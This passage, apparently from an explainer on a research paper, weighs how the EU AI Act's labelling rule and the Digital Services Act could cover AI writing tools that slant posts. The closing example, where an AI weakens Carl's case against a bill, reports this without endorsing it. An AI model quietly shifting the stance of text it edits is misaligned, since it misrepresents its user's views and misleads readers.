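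| AI Act, disclosure | Publishers must label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest | The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to elections, public debate and basic rights | Courts may not treat slanted edits as such a risk |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and its requirements have been taking effect in stages, though the paper describes it as not yet in force.

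The case for applying the Digital Services Act seems the strongest, because it covers harm to public debate whether or not a platform intended it. The researchers accept that slanted edits could do such harm, but say more research is needed to establish the link. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies in the current political climate.

Wider labelling might make readers more careful, as the researchers suggest, but a label wouldn't show which way the AI had shifted a post. If Carl's post had a label, Ruth would know that he had used AI, but not that he had originally made a stronger case against the bill.
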